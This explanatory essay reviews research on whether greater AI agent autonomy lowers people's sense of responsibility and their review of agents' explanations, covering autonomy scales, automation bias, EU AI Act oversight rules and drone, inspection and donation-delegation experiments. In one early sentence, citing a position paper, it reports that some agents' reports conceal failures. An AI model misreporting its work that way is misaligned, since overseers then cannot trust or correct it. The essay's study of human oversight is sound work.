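# How AI autonomy affects people's sense of responsibility and their review of explanations

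## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI agents are software systems that carry out multi-step tasks for people, such as booking travel, writing code or compiling a report. Most also give some account of their work, such as a plan, a log of actions or a closing summary with reasons. Companies and lawmakers rely on people to use these accounts to catch mistakes. Researchers in psychology, law, software engineering and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have asked whether people still do this when the system makes more of the decisions.

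For example, a woman asks an agent to book a train and a hotel for a conference. A few minutes later, the agent reports that it has finished and shows a paragraph explaining that it chose the hotel because it is close to the venue and within budget. The paragraph also gives a non-refundable rate and an arrival date of the 14th, but the conference starts on the 13th. She presses "Accept" without reading the paragraph.

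One possible explanation of her behaviour is that she feels less responsible for the booking because the agent made the choices. She is then less motivated to review what the agent tells her, so she misses the wrong date. The general claim is that when a system has more autonomy, people feel less responsible, which makes them less motivated to review what it tells them, and so they miss more errors.

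The chain is plausible, but each link needs its own evidence. An experiment can show that people feel less responsible when a machine decides without showing that they also read less, and records of people approving an agent's work unread don't show how responsible those people felt. "Review" here covers opening an explanation, reading it, and checking it against evidence, and a person may do the earlier steps without the later ones. "Explanation" means anything a system shows about why it decided or acted, from a written rationale to a list of the factors it used.

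Missed errors also have other causes. The woman may be tired, or she may have used the agent forty times without a fault and reasonably concluded that reading was not worth her time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face prompt after prompt stop paying attention to what they approve. It adds that agents generate material faster than anyone can meaningfully review it, and that some agents' reports conceal failures, which careful reading of the report alone would not reveal. These causes lead to the same missed error but call for different remedies. Making people answerable for outcomes might help someone who feels no responsibility, but it would do little for someone with two hundred prompts to clear.

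### How much the system decides

An AI system's autonomy is how much it decides and does without a person choosing or approving each step. Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles.

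A single scale of automation doesn't show which parts of a task the machine does. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four types of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each can be automated to a different degree. One automated travel agent might search every hotel in the city, rank them, and leave the choice to the customer. Another might wait for her to name a hotel and then handle the booking alone. Both automate about half the job, but the first gives her a ranking to accept or question, while the second takes the booking out of her hands. If choosing ties people to an outcome, their sense of responsibility should depend more on who chooses than on the total amount of automation. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation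 changes human work as well as replacing it. For example, a person who no longer picks hotels now has to check the ones the machine picked.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. It illustrates all five with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and holds the model, its tools and its computer environment fixed throughout.

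| Level and user's role | How the work goes in the example | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and completes code | Everything; the agent acts only on request or after approval |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the two divide the tasks | Edit the plan and the shared document, or take over the agent's work at any time |
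| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and executes, and asks the user for preferences and expertise | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, with possibly no way to take control directly |
| 4. Approver | The agent displays its plan for information only, then asks for passwords and for confirmation of the report's format | Approve or reject when asked |
| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision and delivers a finished report | Read the activity log, or press an emergency off-switch |

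The level names are easy to confuse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, also presents a scheme that calls the AI a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. Feng and colleagues use those words for the user, and in the opposite order.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, because the same agent can run at any of the five levels. This separation is useful for testing the chain because, outside the laboratory, developers tend to give more autonomy to more capable systems, and people have good reason to check a capable system less. If people check a strong autonomous agent less than a weak assistant, a study comparing the two cannot show whether they feel less responsible or have good reason to trust the agent more. A cleaner test varies who decides and keeps accuracy the same.

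Even then, moving up a level of autonomy changes several things at once. An approver makes fewer choices than a collaborator, but also sees less of the work in progress and has fewer ways to correct it. An observer who ignores the log may feel no responsibility, or may have noticed that the only way to act on it is to shut the agent down. At the approver level, Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" by disengaged users, but they leave the question open and offer no measurements.

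Researchers also dispute how much such scales can predict. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another human factors researcher, David Kaber, agreed with him that these models may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, leaving a frustrating gap between prediction and observation. It seems safest to use the levels to describe how a system is set up, and to measure what people do within it.

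Bainbridge (1983) gives an older reason to expect trouble at the upper levels, one that doesn't depend on responsibility. Writing about industrial process plants and flight decks, she described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to take over in abnormal conditions, which are the hardest. But the operator has little to do in normal running, and so gets out of practice and loses track of the state of the plant. Mitchell and colleagues extend this to AI agents, suggesting that a developer who has let an agent write the code for months may be less able to judge it. That developer could miss an error despite feeling entirely responsible and reading every line.

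### Senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several meanings in this literature, and the hotel booking separates them.

*Causal responsibility* is the share of the outcome that a person's own choices determined. The woman set the task and accepted the result, but the agent chose the date. *Felt responsibility* is how far she feels answerable for the booking. *Attributed responsibility* is how much blame people assign to each party. Her employer, who has paid for a useless night, may divide the blame between her, the agent and the company that sells the agent. Researchers often ask participants to divide the blame, so an attribution can also come from someone involved. *Legal responsibility* concerns who must pay or face a penalty under the law, regardless of how anyone feels. The four can differ widely. For example, her employer may blame her entirely for a date she didn't choose,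 while she feels the software is at fault.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* draws a related distinction from the German philosopher Hans Jonas. In its account, companies' "responsible AI" programmes attend to legal and moral liability but neglect the *sense* of responsibility, which includes thinking critically and considering the consequences of one's acts in advance. The distinction is helpful, but the definition makes reflection part of the sense of responsibility, so no experiment could find someone who has that sense but does not reflect. Testing the chain requires a narrower definition that separates the feeling of responsibility, measured by asking people, from the act of reviewing, measured by watching what they do.

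Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame or credit, not whether anyone assigns it. In a tradition going back to Aristotle, philosophers usually set two conditions for it. The causal condition, often called the control condition, requires that the person's act or omission contributed to the outcome and that they could have done otherwise. The epistemic condition requires that they knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, what they were doing and what might follow.

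Autonomy mainly affects the causal condition, since a person has less control when the system decides more, while review mainly affects the epistemic condition. The woman did not know that the hotel date was wrong, but it was on her screen, and on most accounts ignorance excuses people only when they are not to blame for it. If the agent had put the date on page ninety of a log and given her ten seconds to respond, she would have a much better excuse. An "Accept" button can therefore formally satisfy the causal condition, because the person could have refused, even when the epistemic condition fails.

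People who feel less responsible when a system determines more of the outcome may therefore be judging the situation accurately. There is more reason for concern when their sense of responsibility falls further than their actual control, and more still under *human oversight*, where someone monitors the system and can correct or stop it. An overseer's causal contribution consists largely of the errors they could have stopped, and it does not shrink merely because the machine made the original choice.

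### When skipping a check is a mistake

Leaving an explanation unread is sometimes harmless. Suppose an agent sorts holiday photographs into albums. Its owner has looked through several hundred and found two in the wrong place, and moving a photograph takes a second, so she stops checking. Her trust is *calibrated*, meaning that how much she relies on the agent matches how reliable it is at this task. The remaining errors also matter very little.

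Now suppose that an agent pays a small firm's invoices, with the same error rate of two in several hundred. The payments are large and hard to recover, and each summary shows the account number next to the one on file. A manager who approves the payments without reading the summaries is showing *complacency*, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. She is complacent even in a month when every payment is correct, because complacency depends on how she checks. To establish it, a researcher needs to know how often the system fails and how much harm a failure does, as well as how many summaries went unread.

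*Automation bias* concerns the resulting decision. A person follows a wrong automated output, or misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If the payment agent marks suspicious invoices, the manager makes an error of omission when she pays a forged invoice because it was unmarked. She makes an error of commission when she refuses a genuine invoice because the agent wrongly marked it, even though the contract that proves it genuine is open on her desk. She may have read everything in the second case, so automation bias can occur without complacency. Complacency can also go on for a long time without producing a wrong decision.

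Psychologists did not always treat complacency and automation bias together. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to both. In those experiments, complacency appeared when other tasks competed with the automated one for the operator's attention, and it affected experts as well as novices. This is an alternative to the explanation that autonomy reduces review by weakening responsibility, since a person with too much to watch may neglect the machine however responsible they feel for the outcome. An earlier paper by Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped. Review takes time, which people weigh against what they expect to learn, so more review is not always better.

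### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act addresses part of this psychology in Article 14, which covers "high-risk" systems, including certain systems used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and AI built into regulated products. It would not ordinarily cover an agent that books hotels. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the firms that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, including with "appropriate human-machine interface tools". Oversight measures must match the system's risks, context of use and level of autonomy. Providers must supply the system to its deployer, the organisation that uses it, in a form that enables overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system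 with a stop button or similar control. The system must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

These requirements are not yet binding. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

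Article 14 covers what overseers can do and what they know. It does not mention whether they feel responsible, although *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists a user's accountability for outcomes among the factors that psychologists associate with automation bias. The two legal scholars also find the duties oddly divided, because the provider must enable awareness of the bias while the deployer controls workload, training and the working environment. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it does not name automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers probably still share the duty, to the extent that they control the causes.

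Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat printing a notice as enough to meet the awareness duty, and they argue that the word "effectively" in Article 14 requires measures that actually reduce automation bias. The psychological evidence supports them, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that neither training nor instructions prevent this bias. Proving a breach would be hard because a single bad decision rarely establishes a bias, and for many decisions nobody can say for certain what the unbiased answer would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could examine the time stamps on oversight decisions for signs of inattention. Time stamps would reveal that an overseer approved a long file in two seconds, but not whether that person was indifferent, exhausted or justifiably confident in the system.

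## Drone overseers who are left with fewer choices

People feel less responsible when a system makes more of the decisions. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Don't blame me*, using a simulated delivery drone. The drone flew itself until it ran into trouble, then a person had to choose how to save it. An AI had already ruled out some possible actions, and the researchers varied how many it left open.

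They recruited 280 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed 274 people's answers. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights. Along with the camera picture, the screen showed readings such as altitude, battery level, wind speed and the distance to the next obstacle. After thirty seconds, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as a broken camera or strong wind, and the interface highlighted the relevant readings. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and six actions took its place: fly higher, fly lower, fly left, fly right, land immediately, or land at a particular location. The participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

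One group could pick any of the six actions. For the other three groups, the AI greyed out all but four, two or one. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) had already described the same experiment in more detail. In the first nine situations, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it selectable. The groups with two or four options could also select the wrong actions that participants in a previous drone study had picked most often, so people with two options had to choose between the right action and a common mistake.

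After each decision, participants wrote down what information they had used and why the other actions seemed less suitable. They then learned whether the drone had survived and, if not, why it had crashed.

In the tenth situation, none of the six actions could save the drone, although some looked plausible. The researchers wanted everyone to experience at least one crash, even a participant whose only option was correct in every other situation. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7, and rated the same statement about the system and its developer. Other items covered philosophers' two conditions for moral responsibility: whether the participant had caused the crash or could have prevented it, and whether they had understood or foreseen it.

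Participants with one option felt less responsible for the crash than participants with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ detectably. People with one option also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt that they knew less about it. They were more accurate over the first nine situations, again with no reliable difference among the other groups, but this gain was guaranteed because their single option was always correct. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit would be less clear with an AI that sometimes left only a wrong action.

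These results may mean that any real choice, however small, is enough to keep people feeling responsible. Faas and colleagues lean towards this view, and warn that designers might exploit it by offering "pseudo-choices" that make no practical difference. But the AI mostly removed actions that few people would have picked anyway, so going from six options to two may hardly have changed the decision. The accuracy results fit this explanation. Random guessing would be right one time in six with six options and half the time with two, yet the overall comparison found no reliable improvement. However, a regression in the 2024 paper does put participants with six options about 15 percentage points behind those with two at the first measurement. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to remove options that people find attractive.

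The 2026 paper is inconsistent about how responsible participants held the AI. In the abstract, Faas and colleagues write that participants' judgements of the AI and its developer did not change between conditions. In the results section, they report that the groups with one and six options differed significantly in their judgements of the AI, but not of the developer. They do not state which group held the AI more responsible, so it is unclear whether participants who felt less responsible themselves shifted some of that responsibility to the AI.

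The timing of the question is another problem. Participants with one option had seen the drone survive every time they pressed the button. Most of those with more options had presumably crashed some drones through their own mistakes, so they had good reason to suspect that they had caused the last crash too. This history of feedback, rather than the number of options in the final situation, may explain part of the gap in felt responsibility.

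The experiment offers only indirect evidence on whether feeling less responsible leads people to make less effort. The AI gave no reasons for greying out an action, so participants had no explanation to review. They answered questions about the work at four points in the session. In the 2024 paper's statistical model, estimated ratings of how important and meaningful the work was fell from about 5.0 to 4.5 in the group with one option, but stayed at about 5.3 or 5.4 in the group with six. Enjoyment, which served as the measure of motivation, did not differ between the groups.

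Participants with one option also decided faster, though they had less to decide. By the ninth situation they took about 2.9 seconds, compared with 3.5 to 3.6 seconds in the other groups. Among participants with a choice, those who found the task more meaningful took slightly longer but were no more accurate. Faas and colleagues judged from the written answers that participants stayed engaged throughout. Having to justify every decision may have helped keep them engaged, and many overseers outside the laboratory don't have to do this.

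### Whether fewer options means more autonomy

Restricting people's choices reproduces one part of giving a system more autonomy. The fewer options participants had, the more the AI decided, and when only one action was left, the AI had in effect made the whole choice. The rest of the work stayed the same. The drone flew itself between emergencies, the display highlighted the same readings, and the participant still had to press a button. Parasuraman and colleagues separated four types of work, and only one of them, choosing what to do, moved from the person to the machine. This makes the comparison much cleaner than one between a simple assistant and an autonomous agent.

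But the restriction also took away participants' power to do something else, which greater AI autonomy need not do. An agent that books a hotel without asking usually leaves its user free to cancel and book another. A drone overseer with one option could only accept or reject the AI's action, and in the first nine situations rejecting it meant a certain crash. Overseers may have felt less responsible because the AI had chosen or because they had no alternative. The restriction was also forced on them, whereas a person who chooses to delegate has made at least that decision.

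An experiment could separate these by leaving all six actions available and having the AI preselect one, which the overseer could change. If people still felt less responsible, the lack of alternatives could not explain it. Faas and colleagues cite a study by Passalacqua and colleagues that comes closer to this. People training for an assembly task felt less autonomous and less motivated when the system selected the best decision for them than when they helped select it. However, feeling autonomous at work is different from feeling responsible for an outcome.

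The one-option arrangement may still be realistic. Faas and colleagues expect that laws requiring a human overseer will sometimes produce jobs in which a person merely approves what an AI recommends. Such a job would fit badly with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse the output. The drone overseer could disregard the recommendation but achieved nothing by doing so.

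### Calculating the human share

Whether people with only one option were right to feel less responsible depends partly on how much they contributed to the outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate a person's share of causal responsibility for an outcome.

Suppose an inspector in a factory accepts or rejects each item with the help of an automated aid, and an observer tries to predict what the inspector will do. At first the observer is uncertain. Then the observer learns what the aid recommended. If this removes all the uncertainty, the aid's output fully determines the inspector's action. If it removes none, the inspector acts independently of the aid. The inspector's share is the uncertainty that remains, divided by the uncertainty at the start:

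Human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's action and Y is the aid's output. H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The entropy of an action is the sum of −p log₂ p over its possible values, where p is the probability of each. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains when the observer knows the aid's output. The share runs from 0 to 1.

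The numerator is the joint entropy of the action and the output, H(X,Y), minus the entropy of the output, H(Y). The 2018 paper gives this formula, but Douer and Meyer's later experimental paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), has H(X) in place of H(Y). That would give the uncertainty about the aid's output given the person's action, rather than the reverse. It appears to be a misprint, since the rest of the definition is correct.

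For example, suppose the inspector accepts half the items and rejects half, and the aid recommends each action equally often. The observer's initial uncertainty is then 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss.

- If the inspector always follows the aid, no uncertainty remains and the human share is 0.
- If the inspector follows it 99% of the time, whichever action it recommends, the share is −(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01), or about 0.08.
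- If the inspector follows it 90% of the time, the same calculation with 0.9 and 0.1 gives about 0.47.

An inspector who departs from the aid one time in ten gets credit for almost half of the outcome. The score does not depend on whether those departures are correct. An inspector who tosses a coin scores 1. One who always does the opposite of what the aid recommends scores 0, and so does one who examines every item carefully and agrees with the aid each time. The model can therefore show how much a person's actions depend on a system, but not whether the person reviewed anything.

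Douer and Meyer used the model to work out what a rational person should do if they know exactly how good the aid is. The better the aid is compared with the person, the smaller the person's share of responsibility. They measured ability by *sensitivity*, which is how well someone or something can tell two categories apart, such as defective and intact items. In their example, the person's share dropped below 20% once the aid was more than twice as sensitive as the person, even though the person made every final decision. The share rises if the aid's designers and the person have different priorities. For example, an aid that flags almost everything to avoid missing a defect is less useful to someone who also cares about wasting good items, so that person should rely on it less.

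### What people contributed and what they thought they contributed

The 2019 paper compares these predictions with what people did. In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. A red or green square showed the aid's classification. Douer and Meyer varied the overlap to make the task hard for half the students and easier for the rest. Every student judged 100 items with an aid that classified 69% of items correctly and 100 with one that classified 87% correctly. After each item, they learned whether they had been right.

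A second experiment with 30 students used the hard version of the task and two aids with the same high sensitivity. One aid had the same priorities as the students. The other caught nearly every defect but also flagged 65% of the intact items.

After working with each aid, students rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's ability and aid | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Student's own rating |
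|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability, weak aid | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low ability, strong aid | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High ability, weak aid | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High ability, strong aid | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low ability, strong aid (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low ability, strong aid with many false alarms (second experiment) | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across these six conditions, the measured share correlated almost perfectly with the prediction (0.98) and closely with the students' ratings (0.94). Both correlations compare six averages, so they show that the conditions fell in roughly the right order but don't show that individual students judged themselves well. Despite the high correlations, students with low ability who used the strong aid took shares of 46% and 43%, far above the predicted 12%. In the first experiment, these students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles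 and copying the aid. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence, since the students overestimated their ability compared with the aid's.

The students had a very capable aid and correctly sensed that they were contributing less, but they still intervened too often, which is the opposite of the failure that the chain describes. People at work may do something similar. Faas and colleagues cite Strich and colleagues' case study of loan officers who had to enter data into an AI system and pass on its decisions. Some began manipulating the data to regain influence over the result.

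The students' ratings also measure something narrower than felt responsibility. The three questions behind them asked how much students had used the aid, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it, but not whether they felt answerable. A separate question asked whether a person using the aid "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, the average answer was 5.9 for the weak aid. For the strong aid, it was 5.0 among students with high ability and 4.3 among those with low ability. Even where the model put a person's contribution to the outcome at only 12%, students tended to agree slightly that the person remained responsible. Douer and Meyer rescaled these answers and found the same pattern as in the students' ratings of themselves. But the original scores suggest that people also distinguish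 between contributing to a decision and being answerable for it.

Students' ratings of their own contribution depended most on how good they thought the aid was, and less on their measured contribution. Relying on the aid's perceived quality worked well in the experiment because students received feedback after every item and could see which aid was better. But a person who approves an agent's reports may not learn for months that one was wrong. If the agent merely seems competent, that person could underestimate how much depends on their own checking.

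### When feeling less responsible is accurate

Douer and Meyer write that operators of very advanced systems may "feel (correctly)" that they have no significant impact. The drone participants who were given one option seem to fit this description. They deliberately rejected the AI's action on only about 3% of trials, so their share of responsibility under the ResQu model would be close to zero.

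Their view of the final crash was also accurate, because no available action could have prevented it. Participants with two, four or six options were equally unable to avoid the crash but felt more responsible for it. Their mistake was reasonable, since they had several plausible actions to choose from and in every earlier situation one of the available actions had worked. If anything, the experiment shows that people with more options took on too much responsibility, not that people escaped responsibility that was rightly theirs.

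Douer and Meyer point out that the ResQu model describes a person's average contribution over many decisions and does not determine who was at fault in a particular case. The model also depends on what the person does, not on what they could have done. The manager who approves every invoice without reading it has a share of zero, even though she could have compared the account numbers and refused to pay a forged invoice. Her low share results from her failure to check, so it cannot excuse that failure.

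A weaker sense of responsibility is therefore accurate when the person could not have caught the error or could not have stopped it. An overseer who has only the AI's recommendation to go on cannot catch an error. The drone overseer with one option might have noticed that the last action was wrong, but could not have saved the drone. The manager has the evidence on her screen and can prevent the loss by refusing, so it would be a mistake for her to feel less responsible, even if forged invoices are rare.

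Douer and Meyer are at least as worried about the opposite mistake, in which organisations hold people responsible for outcomes they barely influenced. They argue that this can expose operators to unjustified liability and self-blame, and refer to the idea of "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the moral and legal blame when a system fails. If they are right, making overseers feel more responsible without giving them more information or power may only make them feel worse about errors they cannot prevent.

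### Feeling in control beside an artificial partner

Psychologists have spent much longer studying a related feeling called the *sense of agency*, a person's feeling of making things happen through their own actions. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, tested how this feeling changes when an artificial partner can also act. Their question came from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when someone else might.

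Participants watched a circle grow on a screen and pressed a key to stop it. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but if it turned red they lost the most. They worked either alone or with "Bobby", a smiling emoji that the researchers introduced as an artificial partner. Bobby was a simple program that stopped the circle on up to 30% of trials, and only when the circle was close to full size. After each trial, participants rated how much control they had felt over the outcome, on a slider from 1 to 100.

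The researchers analysed 123 participants in the first experiment and 102 in the second. When participants worked with Bobby instead of alone, average control ratings fell from 68.7 to 63.5 in the first experiment and from 71.6 to 62.0 in the second. The second experiment also had a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act, and ratings there averaged 69.7, not reliably different from working alone. The drop therefore seems to depend on the partner's ability to act rather than its presence.

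These ratings come only from trials in which the participant stopped the circle. Bobby did nothing on those trials, and the participant's key press produced the outcome just as when they worked alone. The ratings look more like an error than anything in the drone study, where the restriction was real. But the participants had some grounds for them. Bobby might have stopped the circle if they had waited, so their action was less necessary than when they worked alone.

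Le and colleagues used the slider to ask participants about control, but did not ask about responsibility. Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, nevertheless describes the participants as feeling less responsible. A person can feel little control over an outcome and still feel responsible for it, as a parent might for a child's behaviour.

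Le and colleagues also measured sense of agency indirectly, through *temporal binding*. People tend to judge the time between their action and its effect as shorter than it was, and many psychologists treat this as a sign of an unconscious sense of agency. Participants heard a tone when they stopped the circle, saw the circle change colour up to 1.25 seconds later, then held down a key for as long as they thought the gap had lasted. In the first experiment, their estimates averaged 98% of the true gap when they worked alone and 91% when they worked with Bobby. In the second, the averages were 89% and 84%. By this measure, participants' sense of agency rose when Bobby could act, even though their ratings of their own control fell.

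In an interview with Dolan, Le suggested that thinking about what the partner might do interferes with people's decision to act and so lowers their conscious sense of control, while an unconscious process tracks their actions more closely to distinguish them from the partner's. *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency* provides earlier evidence that the conscious and unconscious processes are at least partly independent.

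But the evidence for the unconscious effect is much weaker. Even with both experiments combined, it only just reached the level Le and colleagues count as support. In the second experiment, time estimates did not differ reliably between Bobby acting and Bobby watching, so this effect may not depend on the partner's ability to act. Researchers also disagree about what temporal binding measures. Some have found it in experiments without any intentional action, which suggests it may reflect a belief that one event caused another.

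In earlier work described in the review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, Obhi and Hall found no temporal binding, a measure of the sense of agency, when people acted with a computer partner, even on trials where participants knew they had caused the effect themselves. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, an experiment with 28 participants, the same measure declined sharply when the partner was a servomotor, a simple motorised device. The control ratings are a better guide to how people feel about sharing a task with an AI, since researchers have found the drop in several similar experiments.

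Those experiments also raise doubts about whether the drop has much to do with AI. In *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis with three experiments, people reported less control with a partner whether they believed it was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. But Le and colleagues cite work by Ciardo and colleagues in which control ratings fell when people worked with a robot but not with a mechanical pump. People may share control with anything they think decides for itself. If so, how an agent presents itself could matter as well as how much it does.

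*Aligning Minds and Machines*, a preprint, describes an experiment that placed people in a simulated self-driving car and varied both the degree of automation and the kind of explanation the AI gave. Automation reduced participants' feeling of control. Explanations partly restored it, especially when they combined what the researchers call "proximal" and "distal" rationales. They restored less of it when the outcome did not match what participants had said they wanted.

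This result complicates the chain in which people first feel less responsible and then neglect explanations. If explanations help people feel in control, someone who stops reading them may feel less control as a result. A study finding that the same people feel little responsibility and read few explanations would not show which came first. An explanation might also restore the feeling of control without giving the person any more power to change what the system does, much as a pseudo-choice would.

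## Handing a donation to an AI or to another person

In the drone study and in Le and colleagues' experiments, the researchers decided how much the machine would do. Outside the laboratory, people often decide this themselves when they choose whether to use an agent. Someone who finds a decision uncomfortable might hand it over to feel less responsible for it. In that case, the wish to avoid responsibility comes first and leads the person to give the system more autonomy.

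In the economics dissertation *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, Hüholt (2026) tested whether people hand over a moral decision more readily to an AI than to another person. Hüholt and Szech (2026) published the same experiments in the journal article *Trusting machines with morality*.

The first study had 800 participants, mostly students at a technical university in Karlsruhe, Germany. They read about two charities that protect young children from life-threatening conditions. They then had twenty seconds to choose between a €5 donation for a mosquito net, which would protect one child, and a €7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. If they did nothing, the money went to the mosquito net. The choice did not affect their pay, and the researchers carried it out for one participant in ten.

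Before choosing, half of the participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and half could delegate it to another participant, whose own choice would then count for both. Anyone who delegated would never find out where the money went. Hüholt did not tell participants how either delegate would decide. The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so its choices imitated those of the human delegates.

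The second study repeated the choice with 894 people in Germany and 3,949 in the United States. Both samples were recruited to match the country's population on age and gender, and the US sample also on ethnicity. For about half of the participants, the donation was hypothetical. A follow-up study with 592 Americans tested whether people avoided human delegates so as not to burden them.

| Study | Delegated to an AI | Delegated to a person |
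|---|---|---|
| First study | 17% | 6.75% |
| Second study, everyone | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Second study, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Second study, hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |
| Follow-up study | 18.6% | 11.0% |

In every comparison, more people delegated to the AI than to another person, although most people made the decision themselves in both cases. In the follow-up study, a third group read that the human delegate had already chosen and had nothing more to do. Only 11.6% of that group delegated, so concern about burdening someone does not explain why fewer people delegated to a human.

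These results are surprising because earlier research found that people dislike machines making moral decisions. Hüholt suggests that people's preferences change when they have to make the decision themselves. Someone who objects to an AI allocating medical treatment may still be glad to let it make a difficult choice for them.

In the first study, participants explained their decisions in their own words. Among those who delegated to a person, 44% mentioned wanting to hand over responsibility, compared with 19% of those who delegated to the AI. Because many more people delegated to the AI, these percentages work out to similar numbers of people, 12 and 13 respectively. The number who expected a better decision from their delegate differed much more, with 30 people saying this about the AI and only one about a person.

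Participants' written answers suggest that the extra people who delegated to the AI did so mainly because they trusted its judgement. Hüholt doubts that these answers reveal people's real motives. "The AI will choose better" is a more respectable reason than "I didn't want to be responsible", and participants had no information about the AI to support that belief.

### When the donation is real

People did not delegate more overall when the donation was real, although Hüholt had expected them to because a real decision carries more responsibility. Delegation to the AI rose by about 4 percentage points, but delegation to a person fell by about 5, which she had not predicted. The gap between the two therefore grew from 5 points with a hypothetical donation to 14 points with a real one.

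Her explanation is that people find it hard to justify passing a moral choice to another ordinary person. They may feel that if a human is going to decide, it should be them. An AI decides differently, so handing it the choice can look like a sensible use of a tool, even to the person doing it.

Hüholt also writes that people were 40% less likely to delegate to the AI when the donation was hypothetical. That figure compares how the stakes affected delegation to the AI with how they affected delegation to another person. The rate of delegation to the AI itself fell from 29.7% with a real donation to 25.9% with a hypothetical one, a drop of about one eighth.

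The real and hypothetical versions also differed in format. With a real donation, participants pressed a button to delegate or clicked "Next" to choose a charity themselves. With a hypothetical one, they picked between two written statements and knew they would never have to choose a charity. Within each version, the format was the same for AI and human delegates, so it does not easily explain why the gap between their delegation rates grew. But the change in format may have raised or lowered both rates, which makes it less certain that real stakes made people both more willing to delegate to the AI and less willing to delegate to a person.

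### Whether delegating made people feel less responsible

After deciding, participants in the second study rated three statements on a scale from 1 to 5: that they wanted to be fully responsible for the decision, that they felt responsible for its outcome, and that they had a moral obligation to make it. Only the second statement measures felt responsibility directly, but the answers to all three followed the same pattern.

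| Delegate on offer | People who kept the decision | People who delegated |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.13 | 3.13 |
| Another person | 3.97 | 3.21 |

People who delegated the decision felt less responsible than people who kept it, by 1.00 point when the delegate was an AI and 0.76 when it was a person. Two thirds of the extra difference with an AI comes from people who kept the decision, who felt more responsible when the delegate they turned down was an AI. People who delegated gave similar ratings in both cases, 3.13 with an AI and 3.21 with a person, so the larger difference does not show that handing a decision to an AI relieves people of more responsibility.

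Participants also chose whether to delegate. Hüholt acknowledges that the study does not settle whether delegating made them feel less responsible or whether people who already felt less responsible were more willing to delegate.

Hüholt randomly assigned people to be offered either an AI or a person, so comparing the two groups gives some indication of whether delegating lowered their sense of responsibility. If delegating had caused the whole difference in ratings between people who delegated and people who didn't, the group offered an AI should have averaged about 0.14 points lower than the group offered a person, because more of its members delegated and delegating would have lowered their ratings more. Combining the averages with the delegation rates instead gives almost the same mean for both groups, about 3.85 for people offered an AI and 3.83 for people offered a person.

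This suggests that much of the difference existed before anyone delegated. When an AI was available, more of the people who felt little responsibility may have handed over the decision, leaving a more conscientious group to decide for themselves. Turning down an AI may also make people feel more responsible for a choice they have deliberately kept, which could hide a real drop among those who delegated. Measuring felt responsibility before and after the choice would help distinguish these explanations.

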